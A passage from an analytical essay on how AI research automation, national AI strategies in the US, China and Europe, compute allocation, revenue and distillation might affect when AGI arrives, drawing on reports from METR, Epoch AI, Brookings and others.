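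METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which counts the cost of chips as well as labour. It is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

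These results suggest that AI was still poor at turning a large experimental budget into new ideas. But the agents started from code that people had already optimised heavily, and stronger models have appeared since. The human cost was also a rough estimate, based partly on interviews with two contributors.

The best reply to the objection comes from METR's work at Anthropic. METR found no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments, or any other bottleneck, would stop further progress over the following 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding, having changed its mind several times as more data arrived, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The finding also covers only 12 months. If a superhuman AI researcher takes longer than that to develop, a company could run short of compute before the feedback becomes strong enough to produce one.

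### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that current methods will lead to AGI. He argues that systems trained mainly to predict text lack an adequate understanding of how the world behaves. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes systems that learn to predict the consequences of events and actions, without predicting every detail, and use those predictions to plan.

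In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead argued that AI should combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, because neural networks are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. If either critic is right, the AI Futures Model could correctly forecast better coding and still give the wrong date for top-expert-dominating AI, because more effective compute wouldn't supply the missing ability.

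Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) makes a more tentative version of the argument. It says current AI seems to lack something, perhaps better memory or the ability to keep learning on the job, though nobody can say exactly what. That makes the claim hard to test, because a critic can name a new missing ability whenever AI acquires the last one.

Neural networks have kept improving since 2022, which counts against the idea that they were about to stop. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which required more than repeating familiar examples. But mathematics offers clear feedback, and success there doesn't show that AI can run a business or learn a new job over several months. LeCun's and Marcus's concerns remain more plausible for that kind of work.

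Forecasters can also reply that past trends include conceptual breakthroughs. For example, reasoning models changed how AI systems use compute, and progress sped up. Forecasters who extend the trend assume that researchers will keep finding ideas of similar importance, so a need for new ideas doesn't by itself imply that AGI will arrive late.

AI might also find the missing idea. A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't need every ability that LeCun or Marcus wants AI to have. It could be poor at learning a new job and still be good enough at designing and testing algorithms to invent a system that learns well. This would bring AGI forward only if current methods can produce such a researcher. If research taste requires long experience and continual learning, the lack of the missing idea would delay the superhuman AI researcher too, and people would have to find the idea at closer to their own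 pace.

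## What the United States, China and Europe have chosen to build

AI can speed up AI research only where somebody has bought the chips and built the agents to do it. In 2026 American companies were furthest along. Chinese companies were some months behind and had much less computing power, and their government mostly wanted them to put AI into factories, clinics and phones. The European Union was trying to help its existing industries use AI while building some of the computing power it lacked.

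The common claim that America pursues AGI and China pursues applications fits the Chinese government's stated priorities fairly well, but is a poor description of the companies in both countries.

### The United States: private money and federal encouragement

The Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and cites a projection of more than $2.8 trillion for American AI computing infrastructure by 2029. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The Index counts money that investors put into AI companies, while the $650 billion is the four companies' own planned spending.

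No federal agency decides how this money is spent. The leading AI companies have put coding first, partly because customers pay well for it and partly because their executives see it as the way to AGI. Qian's essay *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the executives' reasoning. Dario Amodei argued in January 2026 that AI good enough at coding and research would start recursive self-improvement, and Sam Altman aims to have AI in 2028 that can build its successor without people. A coding agent such as Claude Code is therefore both a product and a research tool, and spending on it can count as investment in applications or in AGI.

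The US federal government has mostly tried to make it easier to develop and use AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for removing obstacles to innovation, building data centres and their power supply, and getting other countries to use American AI. It sets no target date for AGI. The White House also wrote in the plan that slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, was limiting AI's benefits, a concern similar to that of Chinese officials.

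The US government's most distinct choice of AI application is science. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers are meant to use the platform to train scientific models and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

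Federal language about AI has become more ambitious than federal policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order in September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order changed only the name. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, which quotes the order, the new term covers whatever American law already defines as artificial intelligence. Mentions of superintelligence in federal documents would therefore rise suddenly in the autumn of 2026 because of the renaming.

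### China: adoption targets and a line about AGI

China's government has published numerical targets for adoption. The main ones are in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and has three deadlines:

- By 2027, smart devices and AI agents should have a penetration rate above 70%.
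- By 2030, the rate should exceed 90%.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society".

The initiative doesn't explain how officials will measure penetration. Its examples of smart devices include AI phones and computers, internet-connected cars, home appliances and wearables. If owning one of these counts, China could come close to 70% just because people replace their phones. Meeting the target would then show little about whether AI had changed how factories or hospitals work.

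AI Plus also supports frontier AI development. The State Council asks for new model architectures, more efficient training, better AI chips and very large computing clusters. It gives no budget, and much of the support would come through procurement, state investment funds and local governments, so nobody can compare a Chinese total with the American one.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, follows the same priorities. According to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, research and development spending is to grow by more than 7% a year, and the core digital industries are to rise from 10.5% of GDP to 12.5% by 2030. None of the plan's twenty headline indicators measures AI directly. Planners classed the digital and research targets as "anticipatory", which is weaker than the "binding" status they gave to targets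 for areas such as air quality and grain.

The plan lists embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots, vehicles or other machines, as an industry of the future, alongside quantum technology, fusion power and 6G. The government intends to set up training environments for robots, develop models to control them and bring humanoid robots to market. It wants to use them where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. A related plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), includes the selection of 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

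The plan also mentions AGI, in half a sentence. In EUCLERA's translation, the government is "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", while Qian translates the last two words as artificial general intelligence. The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and when officials used it in 2017 it could safely be read as general-purpose AI. Qian seems right to argue that this is no longer so, because the plan mentions general-purpose large models separately. But the clause includes no date, funding or responsible agency, and the plan's summary doesn't mention AGI. For very large computing clusters, the plan proposes only feasibility studies. In what Qian calls an "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" position, China's leaders have kept the option of pursuing AGI open without committing much to it.

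### The European Union and other countries

European officials have put most of their effort into helping established industries use AI. In October 2025 the European Commission launched its Apply AI strategy, with about €1 billion for adoption in the public sector and in industries such as health care, manufacturing and energy. The Commission also wants AI "gigafactories", large computing centres where European companies and researchers could train advanced models. It originally planned up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and set aside €20 billion to attract private partners. That €20 billion is a small fraction of what four American companies intend to spend in 2026 alone. The gigafactories wouldn't by themselves create a company able to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic.

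Among other countries, India approved a programme of about $1.25 billion in 2024 to subsidise chip rental for researchers and start-ups and fund models in Indian languages. South Korea is funding domestic companies to build a national model to avoid depending on foreign ones. The United Arab Emirates has offered land, electricity and capital, and in 2025 agreed to host a five-gigawatt data-centre campus with American partners, which makes it as much a supplier of computing power to other countries as a developer of AI.

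### Testing the AGI-versus-applications claim

The best evidence for the claim comes from China's leaders. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, points to a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, where Xi Jinping said that China had rich data, a complete industrial system and a vast market. The official headline called for an "application-oriented approach". At the 2024 meeting of China's legislature, most delegates regarded AGI as distant and detached from economic reality, though some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" a year earlier. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has contrasted China's interest in practical development problems with the American pursuit of AGI.

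However, Qian reports that the lecturer at the same Politburo session was Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the real world and deal with people, as well as process data. His invitation shows that a scientist with views on AGI had access to the leadership. It is harder to tell whether he changed any minds, but the wording of the Five-Year Plan a year later is close to what Chinese AI scientists had been proposing.

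China's AI companies state the goal much more openly. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, have both named AGI as their aim. Semafor reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI development, and that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, would spend the proceeds of a stock-market listing on its own attempt. MiniMax's chief executive and the heads of several state-backed institutes have also described routes to AGI. Some of these people were raising money when they spoke, so their statements warrant the same skepticism as those of American executives. Many of the Chinese leaders expect AGI to need robots and experience of the physical world, which would make it take longer than Amodei describes.

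The companies' actions are better evidence than their announcements. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said that AI was generating 80% of its new code, the same share that Anthropic reported by July. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that found more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days, and presented the work as a contribution to AI Plus. Neither organisation used the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are all investing heavily in coding agents. An analyst who searches Chinese documents for mentions of AGI will miss this work, whereas a search for "super intelligence" in American documents now finds too much.

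The claim about the United States has a similar problem. OpenAI and Anthropic want to build AGI, but their fast-growing revenue comes mostly from people and companies using AI for ordinary work. Brookings counts Waymo and Tesla as world leaders in autonomous driving, a physical application that China's planners also value. The four companies behind the $650 billion also need data centres for the advertising, cloud computing and software they already sell.

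The United States and China differ in degree, most clearly in government policy. The Chinese government sets targets for AI adoption, which the US government mostly doesn't do. American companies have far more compute for frontier models, while Chinese companies give away more of their models and have put AI into more kinds of consumer hardware. Both countries have companies that want to build AGI and sell applications to fund it.

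### How far Chinese models are behind

Estimates of the gap disagree because they use different measures and dates. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, expresses it in months. China Daily, a state newspaper, gives a percentage in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* report results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

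| Date | What was compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index | China seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About eight months behind | CAISI |
| April 2026 | Top models, in Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% behind | Caixin Global |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 among all models | Third | The Korea Times |
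| September 2026 | Kimi K3 among all models | Ninth | The Korea Times |
| October 2026 | Top models | About 3% behind | China Daily |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 | Tom's Hardware |

A gap as small as 3% can represent many months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 two weeks later, about 6% lower. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, nearly eight months before DeepSeek reached about the same score. Percentage gaps also depend on where a scale starts, so adding 100 points to every score would shrink the gap without making any model better.

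The date of the comparison matters just as much, because the gap looks smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just after an American one. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one popular leaderboard and cost 40% less, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the lead might have disappeared. Two months later, new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth. An average over several years is therefore more informative than any single ranking, and on that basis seven months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead up to the end of 2025.

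The gap may then have narrowed for a while. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. By November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware reports estimates of up to nine months, though Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, which put Chinese models slightly further back. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models that companies use internally.

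Part of China's position depends on American models. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that the accusation covered six companies, but that analysts saw other explanations for their progress. Brookings also attributes only part of China's progress to distillation, because Chinese laboratories publish technical advances that American researchers recognise. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, slower American progress would slow theirs too, and better American defences against it would widen the gap.

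### The gap in compute, and Chinese executives' odds

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese AI leaders described American computing infrastructure as one to two orders of magnitude larger than China's, or ten to a hundred times. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, they gave quite different odds of catching up:

- Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%.
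- Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening.
- Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thought three to five years was a realistic time in which to catch up, if China could solve its shortage of advanced chipmaking machines.

Tang sounded more confident by June. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". By November, according to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. Tang's view has swung even though few people know the Chinese industry better, so no single executive's odds should be treated as settled.

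Chinese companies get surprisingly good results with the compute they have. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, roughly 16 times as many. Kimi scored 145 on the index three months after GPT-5 scored 150. Such results come partly from mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of a network for each piece of text, and from quantisation, which stores the network's numbers less precisely. Brookings reports that Alibaba's version of quantisation can halve the memory a model needs without hurting its performance. But American companies can also use efficient methods, and they have many more chips.

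China's other advantages don't make up for the shortage. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, considers three of them:

- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but spare power can't replace missing chips and memory.
- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones.
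- **Data.** Laboratories in both countries begin training on largely the same internet text, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese. Later stages of training need specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is younger.

### Choice or chip shortage

The Chinese government's preference for AI applications is mostly a choice rather than a result of US limits on chip exports. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but in 2017 the State Council had already set targets for the size of China's AI industry and asked for AI across manufacturing, farming and public services. China also had domestic reasons to want applications, including a very large manufacturing sector and a shrinking workforce.

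China's AI companies wanted to compete at the frontier, but export controls kept their training runs smaller, even though they have gone to great lengths to get more compute. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. A company content to build modest models for factories would have little reason to train in Malaysia or buy smuggled chips.

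Those routes are now closing. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released a rule on remote access to American chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, while the largest American clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting a Chinese-owned company more computing power than the limit.

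Companies reported the effects of the controls within weeks. Tencent's president said training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive warned that its shortage could worsen over the next two years. Both companies have stockpiles and other sources of income. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are more exposed because they make no profit and need new models to attract investors. They also talk the most about AGI, so the controls may make the Chinese industry look more focused on applications even if no company's ambitions have changed.

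The Chinese government has caused part of the shortage. Washington approved the sale of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, but the Chinese government has in effect blocked imports so that companies will buy domestic chips. It accepted less compute now for a chance of independence from foreign chips. UBS, a bank, expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That would make China more independent but wouldn't necessarily give it more compute, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall. Only about a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese company CXMT produces is usable so far.

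China builds robots partly by choice and partly because of constraints. It can make them cheaply and wants them for work that too few people will do. Qian adds that laboratories short of chips have an incentive to favour theories of AGI in which chips matter less, just as American companies with plenty of chips have an incentive to favour ones in which compute is decisive.

### Who is using AI

The available figures on AI adoption contradict each other. The government-run China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of China's population. Microsoft estimated that only about 15% of working-age people in China used AI that year, compared with more than a quarter in the United States. China might be ahead of the United States by the first figure but is far behind by the second.

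The difference in methods probably explains much of the gap. The Chinese centre surveyed people. Microsoft started from data on the use of its own products and adjusted them, but these data capture little of the AI use in China, where people use Doubao, DeepSeek and other domestic apps. A survey can overcount, because someone who has tried a chatbot once may count as a user.

Business surveys are also hard to compare. In 2025 about 9% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, while the EU's statistics office found that 20% of European firms used it. This doesn't necessarily mean Europe is ahead, because the American survey included very small firms and asked about the previous two weeks, whereas the European one left out firms with fewer than ten employees and asked about a list of technologies.

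Other evidence favours China in some areas. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports that experts think China leads in consumer apps. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have released a phone whose assistant can operate other apps on its own, though it has had trouble getting access to major ones such as WeChat. Brookings notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Downloads measure interest more than use, and many of the users are outside China. The American company Airbnb, for example, runs its customer-service agent largely on Alibaba's Qwen.

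Together, the data don't establish that either country is ahead in adoption overall, but they do show that a national target is poor evidence of actual use. China's 70% goal is what the State Council wants to reach by 2027, so commentators are wrong to cite it as evidence that China already leads.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

The argument that adopting AI matters more than leading at the frontier owes a lot to Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that when a technology is useful in almost every industry, as electricity and computing are, a country gains power through diffusion, meaning how widely and how well its whole economy uses the technology. Ding also argues that the benefits take decades to build up. The book challenges the common view that a country becomes powerful by inventing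 new technologies first and dominating the industries that make them.

Ding's evidence comes from two historical cases. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals and much of the underlying science, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing across more of its economy and overtook its rivals. In the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But the United States spread computers through more industries and stayed ahead. In both cases, he credits the institutions that trained many ordinary engineers more than the few that produced famous inventors.

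The theory seems to support AI Plus, but Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. If that is still true, the government's targets address a real weakness but may not overcome it. The theory could also be wrong about AI. If a very capable AI helps people adopt it, the first country to have it might not have to wait decades for the benefits.

Even if Ding's theory is right, it explains which country gains from a technology and has little bearing on when AGI arrives. China could have AI in nearly every factory by 2030 and grow richer than its rivals, whether an American company with a few thousand researchers reached AGI first or nobody reached it at all.

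## How a choice of applications could change the date

Ding's theory concerns which countries gain from AI. For a country's choice of applications to change when AGI first arrives, four things have to be true:

1. The country moves money, chips or people from one use of AI to another.
2. The move changes something that frontier progress depends on, such as the compute available for research.
3. The country is close enough to the frontier for its own progress to affect when AGI first arrives.
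4. Companies and governments elsewhere don't make up the difference.

If any one of these is false, the date stays roughly where it was.

### Where the argument can fail

Companies do move resources to applications, but the move is sometimes a result of slower frontier work rather than its cause. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports, for example, that several Chinese AI companies short of computing power turned to application suites for growth as their model updates slowed.

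A large move into applications may also have no effect on frontier research. Jia Zijian, who founded the education company Inspired AI, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that very few application companies train their own models, and those that do don't need the most advanced chips. A government could pay thousands of such companies to put AI into schools and factories without reducing the number of chips available to frontier laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Many changes in how the rest of the world uses AI would therefore not reduce these developers' compute.

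A country's distance from the frontier matters because the arrival date of AGI is the date when the first one is built. Suppose one country would build AGI in January 2030 and another would follow seven months later, which is roughly how far Chinese models have trailed American ones. If the second country focused on factory AI instead and took three years longer, AGI would still arrive in January 2030. The second country's choice could change the date only if it might otherwise have overtaken the leader, or if the leader depended on its work.

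Other countries can also use resources that one country stops using. After the United States restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, data centres in Asia had spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Companies from other countries can rent those chips, so some of the computing power that Chinese laboratories lost may still go into AI research.

Rivals' responses might instead make the effect larger. Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. If China turned to applications and fell further behind, the United States could slow down more, which could delay AGI. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Americans who always want a larger lead wouldn't slow down even if China turned to applications.

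### Compute for users or for research

AI companies use much of the same hardware to serve customers and to do research, so in the short run a popular application takes compute away from research and delays AGI. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while for his own team "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources" (Business Today, 2026).

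A company can keep computing power for research by turning customers away. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscriptions in July because demand had outgrown its computing power. In October, after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, subscribers complained that they reached their usage limits after a few complex tasks. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes a small test in which the old subscription provided almost twice as much use as the new one.

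Serving customers mostly competes with experiments, because the final training run of a model uses only a small part of a company's research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies over periods of about a year in 2024 and 2025:

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
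| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for things like small-scale tests, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A company that moves chips from research to serving customers may therefore still train its next model on schedule, but with fewer new ideas in it. A Chinese company could also gain only a limited amount by stopping service to its users, since the table shows that OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax.

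Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the delay at a company with more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the prospectus Anthropic filed before its planned stock-market listing. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of this, and serving free users took perhaps another 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

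If Anthropic had served no users and given all its compute to research, its research compute would have been at most 1.5 times as large, or about 0.6 doublings more. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, so it doubles every six months. If compute grows as fast as spending, serving users delayed Anthropic's research by at most about three and a half months.

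The delay would be longer at a company that uses most of its compute to serve customers. Lin gave no exact share, but if customers used three-quarters of the compute, moving all of it to research would quadruple the research compute. That is two doublings, which would take a year at Anthropic's rate of growth and longer at a company that can't get chips as quickly.

### Revenue that pays for more compute

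Customers also bring in money, which can buy more chips and make AGI arrive sooner. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion. Over the same period, its compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold, although it was serving far more people. The share of compute going to paying customers fell from 44% to 27%.

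Revenue didn't pay for all of this directly. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by the end of June and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. Fast-growing sales helped mainly by persuading investors and lenders that the company could pay them back.

Lenders had started taking that risk before most of the sales arrived. In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan, much of it arranged before revenue surged in 2026. The chip company Broadcom, which profits from the project, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. But investors also lent $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest,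 compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

A company can therefore expand its computing budget before it has a successful application, but lenders won't wait indefinitely for one. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts Anthropic's total spending commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. Quarterly revenue more than doubled in spring 2026 but grew by less than 50% in the summer. If demand for coding agents is close to its limit, the money for later compute could run short.

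It also takes time to turn revenue into research. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so strong sales in late 2026 might lead to a contract that delivers chips in early 2028. That would be too late to help build a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but early enough to help build AGI in 2035. The sooner people expect AGI, the more weight they should therefore give to the compute that applications use now, relative to the money they earn.

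This channel is much weaker in China. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. Export controls also prevent Chinese companies from freely spending what they earn on the best chips. Moonshot turned away people who wanted to pay for Kimi K3, which suggests that computing power limited it more than demand did. While the controls hold, a popular Chinese application uses up research compute and does little to replace it.

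The type of application also affects how much money AI developers have to spend on compute. A company that pays Anthropic for every task its coding agents perform helps fund the next round of compute, while a factory that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

### Data and feedback from use

Wide use of AI could also make AGI arrive sooner by producing the data that better models need. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes this data as one advantage of China's emphasis on adoption.

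Such data would help most in post-training, the refinement of a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. This stage needs examples of people or agents doing specific work, ideally with a record of whether they succeeded. Post-training has also become more important. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

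Some developers already collect these examples from real use. The Shanghai Innovation Institute built a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records directly into training. Coding agents suit this method well because their results are easy to check, whereas the developers of a recipe chatbot get little information about whether the meals were good.

China's hundreds of millions of users haven't given its laboratories an obvious advantage. Qian reports that the laboratories still buy specialised training data and practice environments, and that Chinese internet companies have little incentive to share data with one another. A hospital's records may help the hospital's own supplier but never reach a frontier developer. Wide adoption therefore probably has little effect on when AGI arrives, except where a developer can see its users' results and learn from them.

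### Where researchers spend their time

If a company moves researchers to products, its frontier work slows and AGI comes later, unless other people can do the research. Chinese companies have few researchers to spare. According to Qian, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

Chinese engineers also spend time making models run on domestic chips, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* identifies as one of the burdens of the compute shortage. This work occupies the same scarce people, but it results from China's choice of hardware and from American controls, not from a choice of application. A laboratory that has to rewrite its software for Huawei's processors would face that work whether it wanted to build AGI or a shopping assistant.

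A country that gives products priority for chips could also lose researchers, who want chips for their experiments. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* discusses Lin's departure from Alibaba, which came while the company was heavily promoting its Qwen app in China. If a reorganisation had left Lin in charge of only one part of Qwen, he would have had fewer chips, but it is speculation that this contributed to his decision to leave.

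Losing AI researchers from China wouldn't necessarily delay AGI for the world. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to Qian. If a researcher left a Chinese company that had lost interest in frontier AI and joined an American one with more chips, the move would slow China's progress but might speed up the world's.

### Coding tools

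Coding is an unusual application because it earns money, produces checkable data and helps its developer do AI research. All three make AGI arrive sooner, although serving customers still uses compute.

Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding-agent services that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. Both figures measure use, which can grow much faster than research progress.

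The speedup could still easily make up for the delay. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, a company gains about 0.7 months of extra progress each month, enough to make up a delay of three and a half months after five months. However, a company could get the direct research benefit by building coding tools for its own researchers without selling them. Selling them also brings in revenue and feedback.

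A national decision about coding is hard to separate from a decision about AGI. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If a government subsidized Anthropic to work on agriculture, it might get some agricultural software, but the company would still have a strong reason to keep building coding agents.

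The same is true of Chinese companies that don't talk about AGI. As Qian argues, automating coding is useful whatever a company believes about how AGI will arrive. A government decision to prioritize AI in factories would slow this work only if it took chips or engineers away from it.

### What countries learn from one another

Progress spreads between countries through published research, open-weight models and distillation, so a country's frontier work depends partly on other countries' choices. Denain and Wu add that a rival can also study a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on repeating it.

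If followers avoid many experiments this way, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu consider the evidence for this inconclusive. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, seems to fit the prediction, with a share of 22.6%, more than twice OpenAI's. But a video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training costs. Without the company's Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's and not far above OpenAI's.

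Recent attempts to stop distillation give more direct evidence that it matters. In September 2026 Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. American companies have since improved their defences. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of those defences, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own changes to the model's design.

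The defences and the chip controls slow different parts of development. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects better defences to affect post-training first, and therefore the updates companies release between major models. He expects the limits on overseas computing to affect the large pretraining runs that produce the major models.

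Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up. It can't by itself produce the first AGI, because the stronger model has to exist before anyone can copy it. It could still make the first AGI arrive sooner if a follower used the chips it saved to try ideas the leader had missed. A closer follower might also frighten the leader into moving faster.

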